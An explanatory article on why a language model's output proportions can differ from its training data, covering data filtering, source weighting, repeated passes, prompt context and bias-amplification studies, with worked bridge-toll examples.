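# Why a model's outputs can differ from the proportions of its training data

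## What it would mean for outputs to match the training data

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing, its training data, in which some languages, opinions, topics and styles are far more common than others. The model's writing often shows different proportions. A model trained mostly on English text will answer a Portuguese question in Portuguese, and a model may express almost only one opinion on a subject when that opinion is just modestly more common in the data than the alternatives. Sometimes the order reverses, and what was rare in the data becomes common in the outputs. Training data shapes what models do at every stage of their development, so the open question is when a simple count of the data predicts the outputs.

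### How text goes in and comes out

Models process and generate text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A corpus is a collection of documents, such as web pages, academic papers or files of computer code. During training, the model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the token that actually came next would have received a somewhat higher probability. This is called next-token prediction. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, applies it to a huge and varied corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

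Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter stage of next-token prediction on selected text, often heavy in mathematics, code and worked instructions. The term has no settled meaning. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, apply it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, while *OctoThinker* (2025) describes it as intermediate between the two in the computation and tokens it uses. The result of pretraining and any mid-training is called the base model. It continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as unready for most practical uses. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model by training it further on demonstrations of good answers, preferences between answers, or rewards for successful answers.

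Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how the training stages compare in size, because the institute publishes the data for each one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training (less than 2% as much), and then another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. The reasoning version was then post-trained with demonstrations, preference pairs and rewards, in that order.

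A user gives the finished model a prompt, such as a question. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, the software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. In plain sampling, the simplest procedure, the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with probability 0.8 is picked about eight times in ten. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, and one can ask what proportion of them have a given property.

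### Three claims of different strength

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents that take a side on whether a city should charge a toll on a bridge, with 800 against the toll and 200 in favour. The corpus share of a property is the fraction of a body of text that has it, so opposition has a corpus share of 80% among these documents. Now suppose someone asks the model 1,000 times whether the bridge should have a toll and sorts the answers.

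The proportional claim is that a property appears in the outputs at the same rate as in the corpus. Here, that would mean about 800 of the thousand answers oppose the toll. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) provides a measure for this, the amplification ratio, which divides a feature's frequency in the outputs by its frequency in the corpus. Under the proportional claim, the ratio is 1. If 960 answers opposed the toll, opposition would have a ratio of 0.96/0.80 = 1.2 and support a ratio of 0.04/0.20 = 0.2, so a modest excess of one view can accompany a fivefold shortfall of the other.

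The monotone claim, which is weaker than the proportional claim, is that raising a property's share of the corpus never lowers its share of the outputs. Suppose the developer trains three versions of the model on corpora in which opposition to the toll stands at 60%, 70% and 80%, and the versions oppose it in 75%, 90% and 96% of their answers, respectively. The proportional claim fails for all three versions, but each increase in opposition in the data increased opposition in the outputs.

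Weakest of all is the correlational claim, that across topics or models corpus shares and output shares tend to rise and fall together. Take four local disputes, in which opposition has these shares:

| Dispute | Corpus share against | Output share against |
|---|---|---|
| Stadium | 20% | 15% |
| Cycle lane | 40% | 35% |
| Curfew | 60% | 70% |
| Bridge toll | 80% | 85% |

Suppose the developer adds anti-toll documents until opposition reaches 90% of the corpus, then retrains, and opposition in the answers drops from 85% to 78%. The monotone claim is then false for the toll. The correlation across the four disputes remains strong, because the toll still has the highest share in both the corpus and the outputs. Anyone who saw only the table would have had no reason to expect the drop.

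Strictly, the monotone claim does not guarantee the correlational one either, because the monotone claim follows one topic as its data changes, while the correlational claim compares topics. For example, one topic's output share could rise from 80% to 85% as its corpus share rises from 10% to 20%, while another's rises from 30% to 35% as its corpus share rises from 80% to 90%. Both topics would satisfy the monotone claim, even though the view that is rarer in the data is more common in the outputs. The correlational claim counts as the weakest because it does not cover what happens when somebody changes the data.

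### A share of what?

All three claims need a corpus share, and the same corpus can supply several. The figure of 80% for the toll counts only documents that take a side. If the whole corpus holds a million documents, opposition makes up less than a tenth of one per cent of it. And if the opponents mostly wrote short comments of 200 tokens while the supporters wrote reports of 2,000 tokens, a count of tokens puts opposition in the minority:

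| Unit | Against | In favour | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that take a side | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| All 1,000,000 documents | 800 | 200 | 0.08% |
| Tokens in documents that take a side | 160,000 | 400,000 | 29% |

Real corpora show gaps of this size. In the pool of text from which Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3's pretraining data, science PDFs make up about 1% of the documents but about 10% of the tokens. In their mid-training data, question-and-answer items that they generated from Reddit posts make up about 43% of the documents but 5.9% of the tokens. Counting only documents that take a side matters as much. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified a sample from the same pretraining data in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and found that left-leaning text made up 3.84% of all the documents but about 64% of those with a leaning.

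No unit of counting is correct in general. Next-token training computes a loss at every token, so longer documents carry more weight. For a yes-or-no question, the natural comparison is with the documents that take a side. To keep the arithmetic simple, the thousand toll documents are all the same length from here on, so opposition is 80% whether one counts documents or tokens.

Measuring proportions in the outputs also requires a rule for which outputs count as the same answer. "No", "I would oppose it" and "The toll is a bad idea" are different strings of tokens but give the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use what they call a collapsing function, which assigns every possible output to one of a fixed set of classes. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in it. In practice, one estimates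 it by sampling many answers and sorting them, which they do with a second language model. The measured proportions therefore depend on the sorting rule, and in particular on how it classifies answers that refuse to take a side.

### Why one would expect a match

The best argument for the proportional claim comes from the training objective itself. Next-token training scores each prediction by the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in the corpus the words "The toll is" lead on to "unfair" 80% of the time and to "fair" 20% of the time. A model that predicts exactly 0.80 and 0.20 has an average loss of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. A model that exaggerates the majority and predicts 0.95 and 0.05 does worse, at 0.64, and one that splits the difference at 0.50 and 0.50 does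 worse still, at 0.69. In general, if q stands for the frequencies in the corpus and p for the model's predictions, the average loss is

H(q) + D(q‖p)

where H(q), the entropy of the corpus frequencies, is out of the model's hands, and D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictions lie from the frequencies. The divergence is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Honest imitation is the unique best policy.

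This also holds for whole documents, because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A perfect imitator that started with no prompt and sampled from its own probabilities would write documents in the same proportions as the corpus. About 80% of those that took a side on the toll would be against it. So the proportional claim is true in at least one idealised setting.

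Models don't match their training data perfectly, but there is decent evidence that training pushes them to imitate it. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) take as a working hypothesis that a model's predictions roughly agree with the statistics of its corpus. They trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch, varying the corpus but not the training recipe, and compared each corpus's word frequencies with those of ten standard tests. On every test, accuracy was higher when the frequencies were closer. Since corpora differ in more than their word counts, they also worked within a single corpus, keeping only the documents whose words best fitted a group of target tests. With the amount of training held constant, accuracy on those tests rose almost linearly as the fit improved, while accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend.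 Word frequencies evidently affect accuracy, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test doesn't measure the share of outputs that express a view, so the result supports the correlational claim more than the proportional one.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on whole answers. They put the same question to a model many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models from half a billion to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Among questions on which they gave one answer about 70% of the time, that answer was right about 70% of the time. The proposed explanation is again that training minimizes the loss. A model that was 70% confident and only 60% accurate could reduce its loss by shifting some probability away from its most likely answer, and long training should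 correct such a simple error, provided the model can anticipate what kind of answer it is about to give. These experiments compare confidence with correctness, averaged over many questions, so a model could do well on them without reproducing the split of opinion in the corpus on any one question. But they do show that token-by-token training can produce sensible proportions at the level of meaning, even though the models were not trained for this directly.

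Some practitioners go much further. Ceron and colleagues say it is widely assumed that model behaviour stems from training data, and James Betker, who then worked at OpenAI, stated a strong version of this in a short blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023). He wrote that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". He had trained many generative models and found that different designs, given enough capacity and training time, converged on the same behaviour when they had the same data. His examples are image generators. The post gives no measurements, but the observation may well be right about pretraining.

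Even if the dataset determines a model's behaviour, the model's outputs need not match the proportions in the data. Determination means that the same data will give the same behaviour, but it doesn't specify the rule from data to behaviour. A model that always voiced the majority view in its dataset would depend only on that dataset, yet it would turn 80% opposition in the data into 100% opposition in its outputs.

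### The six assumptions

The loss is lowest when the model's outputs match the training data in each context. The conditional distribution gives how often each output occurs in a given context, such as a prompt, and the marginal distribution gives how often it occurs over all contexts. A corpus share of 80% is a marginal figure, but users only see the model's responses to prompts, often after several further stages of training. Getting from 800 documents in 1,000 to 80% of the answers requires the following assumptions.

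1. The text counted is the text trained on, so that all 1,000 toll documents reach the model, and each of them equally often.
2. The prompt calls up the same mix of contexts as the whole corpus, so that a question about the toll draws on forum posts, editorials and engineers' reports in the proportions in which the corpus contains them.
3. What the model absorbs is proportional to share, so that 800 documents have four times the effect of 200.
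4. Only the counted passages bear on the answer, and documents about other tolls, or about taxes and traffic in general, make no difference to it.
5. The software draws outputs at the learned probabilities, so that a learned probability of 0.8 becomes 80% of the answers.
6. Later training leaves those probabilities alone, and post-training alters at most the tone and format in which the model opposes or supports the toll.

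The six assumptions together are enough for the proportional claim, but not all of them are necessary, because errors can cancel. For example, if the prompt pushed opposition up to 90% and post-training brought it back down to 80%, two assumptions would have failed but the prediction would still be correct. The monotone claim needs weaker assumptions. It holds under any distortion, as long as more of a view in the data never leads to less of it in the answers.

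## Which text is trained on, and how often

The first assumption, that every toll document reaches the model equally often, is false for practically every large model, because developers discard most of the text they collect, then weight and repeat what remains. It is also the easiest assumption to correct, since anyone who knows the filters and sampling weights can measure proportions in the training mixture instead of in everything collected.

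### From the crawl to the pool

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 releases of it, which held 252.6 billion documents. They removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated lines, and pages with no English. That left 38.8 billion documents. They then removed duplicates. Two-thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others, and 23% of the rest were near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different footers. Finally, they cut long strings of boilerplate that recurred across pages. The finished web pool had 9.7 billion documents, less than 4% of the original.

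None of these steps filters text by opinion, but any of them can shift the balance of opinion. Suppose 300 of the 800 documents against the toll were copies of a single petition. Exact deduplication would keep one copy, leaving 501 documents against and 200 in favour, so opposition would drop from 80% to 71%. The copies arguably ought to count, since 300 people bothered to post them. Ettinger and colleagues regard the number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but they discarded it so that they could later repeat good text on purpose.

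A small classifier, trained on examples of good and bad text, scored each page for quality. The good examples came from instruction datasets, chat logs and a collection of plain-language answers to Reddit questions, and the bad ones came from ordinary web text. A high score therefore means, roughly, that a page resembles the answer to a question. If supporters of a toll mostly write explainers and opponents mostly write angry comments, such a classifier will favour the supporters' pages, even though it wasn't trained to judge opinions about tolls.

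### Weights and passes

The developer next decides how much of the training to spend on each source. The mixing ratio or weight of a source, w, is the fraction of training tokens drawn from it, and this is its share of the training mixture, however large or small the source is. If the source holds S tokens and the whole run uses T, then

passes over the source = w × T / S

A pass, also called an epoch, is one complete run through a source. Small sources with high weights get several passes, while a large source may get less than one. In the experiments in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), for example, a knowledge-rich dataset of under a billion tokens typically gets more than one pass, but training ends long before the model has seen all of the trillion-token web source mixed with it.

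GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is a well-documented early case. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) lists the size of each data source and its weight in a training run of 300 billion tokens. Each source's share of the collection, shown below, is calculated from its size.

| GPT-3 source | Tokens | Share of collection | Weight in training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
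| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (web pages) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

For Common Crawl, the formula gives 0.60 × 300 / 410 = 0.44, which matches the published figure. For Wikipedia it gives 3.0 rather than the published 3.4, a difference that rounding in the published size and weight could explain. Rounding can't explain the difference for WebText2, where the formula gives about 3.5 passes and the published figure is 2.9. Even so, Wikipedia's share of the training mixture was about five times its share of the collection. Brown and colleagues gave more weight to the sources they considered better, and accepted a little overfitting in exchange.

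The practice has continued. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier open corpus, describes extra weight for knowledge-rich documents as common. For Olmo 3, one can compute the passes by dividing the tokens in the mixture by the tokens in the pool:

| Olmo 3 source | Share of pool | Share of mixture | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
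| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| FineMath (maths web pages) | 0.37% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

These figures describe the full mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens. The larger of the two Olmo 3 models stopped at 5.5 trillion, so it made about 7% fewer passes. Wikipedia gets about two-thirds of a pass in this mixture, compared with 3.4 passes in GPT-3. Some of its content returns in mid-training as 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that a model wrote about Wikipedia passages, which a count by source name would miss.

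Ettinger and colleagues chose the weights by experiment. They trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mixture, and fitted a regression to predict test performance from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, while limiting repetition of any one source to roughly four to seven passes. Science and software pages make up a far larger share of the resulting web text than of the pool. A billion-parameter model trained on the new web mixture did better on average than one trained on the natural proportions, but worse on 13 of 54 tests. Changing the tests to favour maths, coding or question answering changed the mixture. The weights therefore depend on what the developer wants the model to be good at, and the tests did not measure views on subjects such as bridge tolls.

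### What an average pass count hides

When a source gets less than one pass, some of its documents are never used in training. If documents were selected at random without repeats, each one in GPT-3's filtered Common Crawl had a 44% chance of being used. This hardly affects the proportions of common views. About 352 of the 800 toll documents and 88 of the 200 would be used, and the larger group's share would rarely differ from 80% by more than three points. But a view found in only two documents would have a 31% chance of disappearing altogether (0.56 × 0.56).

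In Olmo 3, chance only partly determines how often a document is trained on. Ettinger and colleagues divided the web pool into 24 topics and 20 quality levels and gave better text more passes. In the example they plot, the worst 40% of documents get no passes and the best 5% get seven. The average of 0.55 passes over Common Crawl therefore combines documents that were used very different numbers of times. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a similar policy, with several passes for the best web text and for machine-written rephrasings of web pages. Its data list also includes large pools of medium-quality text that got zero passes, so a source can appear in a model's documentation without being used in training.

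Weighting sources differently can change the balance of opinion in the text a model is trained on. Suppose that 750 of the toll documents are forum posts, 700 against and 50 in favour, and the other 250 are news articles, 100 against and 150 in favour. The developer trains for half a pass over the forum posts and three passes over the news articles.

| | Against | In favour | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
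| Collection | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Forum posts × 0.5 | 350 | 25 | 93% |
| News × 3 | 300 | 450 | 40% |
| Training mixture | 650 | 475 | 58% |

A model that imitated its training mixture perfectly would now oppose the toll in 58% of cases. Someone who compared that figure with a count of the collection would wrongly conclude that the model had moderated its sources' opinions. Reversing the majority by weights alone would take more than 13 times as many passes over the news as over the forum posts. For comparison, FineMath got about eight times as many passes as Common Crawl in Olmo 3. A quality filter that removed the forum posts would reverse the majority on its own, leaving opposition at 40%.

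With fixed source weights, a view's share can rise in the collection and fall in the training mixture, so even the monotone claim can fail. Suppose the developer repeats the crawl a year later and finds far more forum text, including 1,750 posts about the toll, 1,550 of them against it, and the rest of the forum source has grown in proportion. Opposition in the collection would rise from 80% to 82.5%. But the forum source keeps the same weight, so each post gets fewer passes, and the toll posts together still count for 375 documents. Of these, 332 are now against the toll and 43 in favour, compared with 350 and 25 before, so opposition in the training mixture falls from 57.8% to 56.2%. The forums make up more of the collection and are still mostly opposed, which raises opposition in the collection, but they are also less one-sided than before, and only that second change affects the mixture.

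The political balance of real corpora varies less than this arithmetic would allow. Among documents with a political leaning, 64% lean left in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Ceron and colleagues found 62% in its more selective mid-training mixture, and 69% in RefinedWeb and 72% in The Pile, two corpora behind other models. They classified the finished corpora and not the discarded text, so we can't tell how much the filters moved the balance in any of them. Still, the four datasets were curated differently and their shares are within ten points of each other, which suggests that a count of one web corpus is a tolerable guide to another for broad political leaning. I expect less stability for a narrower topic, where one or two sources may supply most of the text.

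### Weighting languages

Developers of multilingual models face the same problem in an extreme form, because the largest language may have hundreds or thousands of times as much text as the smallest. A common solution is temperature-based sampling, which sets the training share of a language in proportion to its size raised to a power α:

share of language i = nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + …)

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens in language i, and α is the inverse of the "temperature". At α = 1 the languages keep their natural shares, and at α = 0 they all get the same share. Values in between shrink the differences. With α = 0.3, a 900 to 1 imbalance between two languages becomes 900^0.3, or about 7.7 to 1, and the smaller language's share of the text rises from 0.1% to 11.5%.

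The larger language keeps the larger share for any α above zero, but the proportions change. Raising the small language's share means repeating its text. If the two languages have 900 billion tokens and 1 billion, and training uses 450 billion in all, the large language gets 0.44 passes and the small one about 52. Whether the small language's 11.5% share of training gives it a matching influence depends on how much the model learns from the later passes.

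### What a repeated token is worth

Published training totals often include repeats. For example, *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes an English comparison model trained on 300 billion tokens, which came from only 112 billion tokens of distinct text. The standard account of what such repeats contribute is by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained models for the same total number of tokens on more or less distinct text and fitted a law in which each repeat is worth a little less than the one before. For U distinct tokens and r repeats after the first pass, the equivalent amount of new text is

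U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−r/R\*))

with R\* at about 15. Four passes are then worth about 3.7 passes' worth of new text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5. The total can never exceed sixteen, however long training goes on. Muennighoff and colleagues put the limit of meaningful gains at around 16 passes.

That law can't describe repetition that does harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured each repeated run against two others, one with a single pass over the same text and one with the same amount of training on entirely new text. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a single-pass counterpart ended up with a higher loss than the single pass. They define the value of a repeated token as

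η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where U is the number of distinct tokens, D is the number including repeats, and U_eq is the amount of new text that would give the same loss. If repeats were as good as new text, η would be 1, and if they were useless, 0. On one billion distinct tokens, four passes gave an η of 0.81 for a model of 59 million parameters and 0.59 for one of a billion. The larger model's four billion training tokens thus did as much good as about 2.8 billion new ones.

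A second pass was nearly as good as new text in all the main comparisons, with η between 0.87 and 1.02. Repeats averaged half the value of new text at four or five passes in short training runs and at about ten in the longest, which used 300 training tokens per parameter. Repeats lost value sooner for code than for prose. For the same distinct text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

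When only some sources are repeated, as in real mixtures, Chai and Xiong found that repetition does about a quarter of the harm implied by their formula for repeating the whole corpus. Their models had at most 2 billion parameters and were trained without weight decay, a standard technique that makes repetition less harmful, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to large models. It is still roughly right to count three passes over the news as three times the text, but 52 passes over a small language are worth far less than 52 times the text.

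These results measure average loss on unseen text. They do not measure how much repeating an article raises the chance that the model expresses the article's opinion or reproduces its text word for word. Repetition can keep making those particular outputs more likely after it has stopped improving the model in general.

### Text seen late in training

A weighted count doesn't account for when in training the model sees each text. This may be harmless when the texts are similar. When Chai and Xiong changed the order of the blocks of text within each pass, the loss changed by less than 0.01 bits per byte (the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text). But placing the repeats of each block directly after one another raised the loss by up to 0.46.

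Developers change the mix of text during training. In Olmo 3, Common Crawl falls from 76% of the pretraining mixture to about 22% of the mid-training mixture, which is also 19% synthetic maths. Meanwhile, the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, is falling. In principle, late documents could have more or less influence than earlier ones. Each late document has less immediate effect because the updates are smaller, but fewer updates follow that could undo it.

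Developers' own trials suggest that text introduced late in training can have a large influence. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports gains on many tests from specialised data introduced at the end of pretraining. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tested candidate datasets in short late runs, usually with 5 billion tokens of the candidate and 5 billion of ordinary web text. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, was 38 points higher after a run with one maths dataset than before it, though some of the gain could come from further training at a falling learning rate. A dataset of questions and answers made from Reddit posts had a better control, a run of equal length on web text alone. The run with the Reddit data scored 3 points higher than the control on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

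The ten billion tokens in a trial run are under 0.2% of the pretraining total, so they would barely affect a count over all of training. But the trials change concentration as well as timing. Five billion tokens are half of such a run, and would have been less than 0.1% of pretraining. Isolating timing would require placing the same text early in one run and late in another, at the same concentration. Until someone does this at scale, reporting the shares for each stage separately seems safer than adding them up.

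### What outsiders can find out

Anyone can check most of these numbers for Olmo 3, although the released mixtures are reconstructions of what the runs sampled. This is impossible for most models. *OLMo* (2024) notes that developers often keep the pretraining data private even when they release the model, and that they often describe the data in too little detail for others to reproduce it. Outsiders may learn what kinds of sources a closed model was trained on and perhaps the total number of tokens, but rarely the filters, the weight given to each source or the number of passes.

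Researchers can sometimes estimate the composition of a model's training data from its outputs. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) studied 92 base models with published weights. They had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from only a start-of-text marker, then used a second model to sort the texts into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing. Where the real composition was on record, the share of web text in the outputs had a correlation of 0.916 with the share in the training data. Sampling base models this way comes close to the idealised setting in which the proportional claim holds. The result is good evidence for the correlational claim for broad kinds of text, but features of style followed the data less closely.

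The method requires sampling freely from the base model, which companies with closed models seldom allow, and it can't recover the number of passes or the order of the text. An outsider with the same public crawl could count the documents about the toll and find that 80% oppose it. Without the source weights, though, the share in the training mixture could be anywhere from 40%, if the developer dropped the forum posts, to 93%, if the developer dropped the news. A filter that selected documents within either source could push the share outside that range.

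## How the prompt selects part of what was learned

The second assumption was that a prompt selects the same mix of contexts as the whole corpus contains. This usually fails because the training objective makes a model's probabilities depend on the preceding text. Even someone who knew the training mixture exactly therefore couldn't predict the model's answers from it alone.

### The loss has a separate minimum in each context

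Take one context c, such as the opening of a news article about the toll. Let q(y|c) be the frequency with which the continuation y follows it in the training mixture, and p(y|c) the probability the model gives to y. The average loss in this context is

−Σ q(y|c) ln p(y|c), summed over y

Now move a tiny amount of probability, ε, from one continuation y to another, z. The loss changes by about

ε × [q(y|c)/p(y|c) − q(z|c)/p(z|c)]

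If the two ratios differ, a shift in one direction or the other lowers the loss. Therefore, all the ratios must be equal at the minimum, so p is proportional to q. Since both sum to 1, p and q are equal.

The loss over the whole corpus is the average of the losses in the separate contexts, each weighted by its frequency q(c):

L = Σ q(c) × [H(q(·|c)) + D(q(·|c)‖p(·|c))], summed over c

A model flexible enough to treat every context differently can minimise the loss for each context separately. A context's frequency determines how much an error there adds to the total loss, but does not change the best prediction for that context. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes the same limit for dialogue, where a pretrained model's probabilities approach the frequencies of human continuations in each context, given enough representative data and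 complete training.

The marginal distribution is the sum of the conditional ones, weighted by how common each context is:

q(y) = Σ q(c) × q(y|c), summed over c

Forum posts make up 75% of the corpus and are 93.3% against the toll, while news articles make up 25% and are 40% against it. The corpus as a whole is therefore 0.75 × 93.3% + 0.25 × 40% = 80% against the toll, but a prompt written like a news article should get answers that are 60% in favour. A model that predicted 80% opposition everywhere would match the corpus as a whole, but its average loss on the choice of side would be 0.50. Training favours a model that predicts 93.3% opposition in forum posts and 40% in news articles, because its loss would be 0.35.

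For an ideal learner, weighting a source doesn't change the proportions of opinion within it, because the weight multiplies the texts on each side of the argument equally. Taking half a pass over the forum posts and three over the news articles lowered opposition in the whole mixture from 80% to 58%, but the news articles are still 60% in favour.

Weights do matter when a prompt leaves the source unclear. Suppose that, in the unweighted collection, text like a plain question about the toll comes from a news article 80% of the time and from a forum post 20% of the time. The ideal answer is then against the toll 51% of the time (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 93.3%). The new weights give the news six times as many passes as the forum, which raises the odds of news from 4:1 to 24:1 and lowers opposition to 42%.

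A view can also become more common in the training data but less common in the answers to a particular prompt. If a later crawl adds 1,000 forum posts against the toll and 50 news articles in favour, opposition rises from 80% to 88% in the corpus but falls from 40% to 33% in answers to the news-style prompt.

However, the prompt is only evidence about the source. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as asking what would follow if these tokens had appeared in the training data. A user can condition the model on an observation, such as the words "New York Times", but not on the fact that an article appeared in that newspaper. Even a web address in the training data could be false or mislabelled. Forum users paste headlines into their posts, so outputs that follow a headline about the toll might support it somewhat less than 60% of the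 time.

Real models also fall short of the ideal conditional distribution. A prompt selects roughly the right part of the training data, but the model's outputs are less varied than that part. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares how identical openings continue in training text and in the outputs of three families of open models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo. It measures diversity as the exponential of an entropy, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds of continuation. In one comparison, with openings of eight tokens and continuations of sixteen, diversity was 457 for the training text and 419 for plain samples from the model. The gap persisted in models of about seven billion parameters.

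### Matching training captions to prompts

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) is the best demonstration of how much the choice of context matters. It examines Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned images from LAION, a public dataset. The model has long been superseded, but few other studies have had both the training data and the outputs to compare.

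They chose 62 occupations and four prompts, including "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]", none of which mentioned gender. For each occupation and prompt they generated 500 images. For the training side, they sampled 500 images per occupation whose captions contained the word. An image classifier then sorted the faces by perceived gender. If G is the percentage of women among the generated images and T the percentage among the training images, amplification is

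A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A positive value means the outputs are further from an even split than the data is. The skew grew by 12.57 percentage points on average, which seems to clearly contradict the proportional claim.

Training captions often differ from gender-neutral prompts, though. On average, 59.5% of the captions contained a gendered word, a pronoun or a recognisable first name, and people add such words unevenly. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that indicated gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in the training images. A gender-neutral prompt resembles the captions without a gender indicator. At those rates, women would make up about 9% of the mechanics in the images with such captions.

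In the published example, women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. They appear in 40% of the training images whose captions indicate gender and 10% of the rest, which matches the outputs. The full results are less tidy, and in the appendix tables women appear in 20.6% of the training images and 0% to 10.6% of the generated ones, depending on the prompt and the version of the model. For most of those prompts, the model exaggerated the skew, even compared with training images whose captions omit gender.

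Seshadri and colleagues tried two ways of selecting captions comparable to the prompts. One removed captions with gender indicators. The other used a text-similarity model to find the 500 captions closest to the prompt for each occupation. The second method also addresses differences in meaning. For example, a random caption containing "president" may be about a business association or a basketball team, while the prompts mostly produce images of heads of state.

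| Training captions compared with the outputs | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Without gender indicators | 8.66 |
| Closest to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest to the prompt, without gender indicators | 4.35 |

Better matching removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. A further test reversed the procedure, using the original training captions as prompts and generating ten images from each. Amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates amplification, because a caption such as "female mechanic" states the gender, and the generated gender matched the training image in 98% of such cases. Captions without gender indicators give a fairer estimate of 2.05 points. Both figures differ from zero by more than chance would explain.

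The remaining 4.35 points have no agreed explanation. This gap was 1.11 points for the prompt asking for a photo of a face but 8.72 for the one asking for a portrait. The wording of the prompt may select further contexts that the caption matching missed. In images from the same model, women made up 9% of attorneys when the prompt asked for "a portrait photo" and 65% when it asked for "a photo of an attorney at work". Stable Diffusion also relies on a separately trained text encoder, whose training data is private and may itself be skewed.

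Five occupations are missing from the averages because their skew changed direction under every prompt. Supervisors, for example, were 65% women in the training images and between 5% and 18% in the outputs of the main version. A measure of amplification can't describe a reversal, so the definition excludes these occupations, but leaving them out makes the model look closer to the data than it was. The rule for matching should also be fixed before anyone looks at the result, because someone who can keep narrowing the training subset will eventually find one that agrees with the outputs. There are reasons for both rules used here that don't depend on the result.

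In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) study image-captioning models. They distinguish the tendency to mention a knife when an image shows a woman from the tendency to mention a woman when an image shows a knife, and argue that data and model must be compared in the same direction. In the toll corpus, 40% of news articles oppose the toll, but only 12.5% of the documents opposing it are news articles. Comparing one figure from the corpus with the other from the model's outputs would show a difference even if the model reproduced the corpus's proportions perfectly.

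### Answering in the language of the question

The same effect occurs with languages. Suppose that 90% of a corpus is English and 1% is Portuguese, and that a Portuguese paragraph is followed by more Portuguese 97% of the time. An ideal imitator would answer a Portuguese question in Portuguese 97% of the time, and would do the same if Portuguese were only 0.1% of the corpus. The content of the answer can still come from the English text, since a model can state in Portuguese facts it learned in English.

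Tests of language confusion measure how often a model answers in the wrong language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) describes the most widely used one, the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. Some of its tasks use prompts written in the language of the expected answer, while others use an English prompt that asks for an answer in another language. The usual score is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. Results on the second kind of task are harder to predict from corpus proportions, because the prompt's language favors a continuation in English while its instruction favors one in another language.

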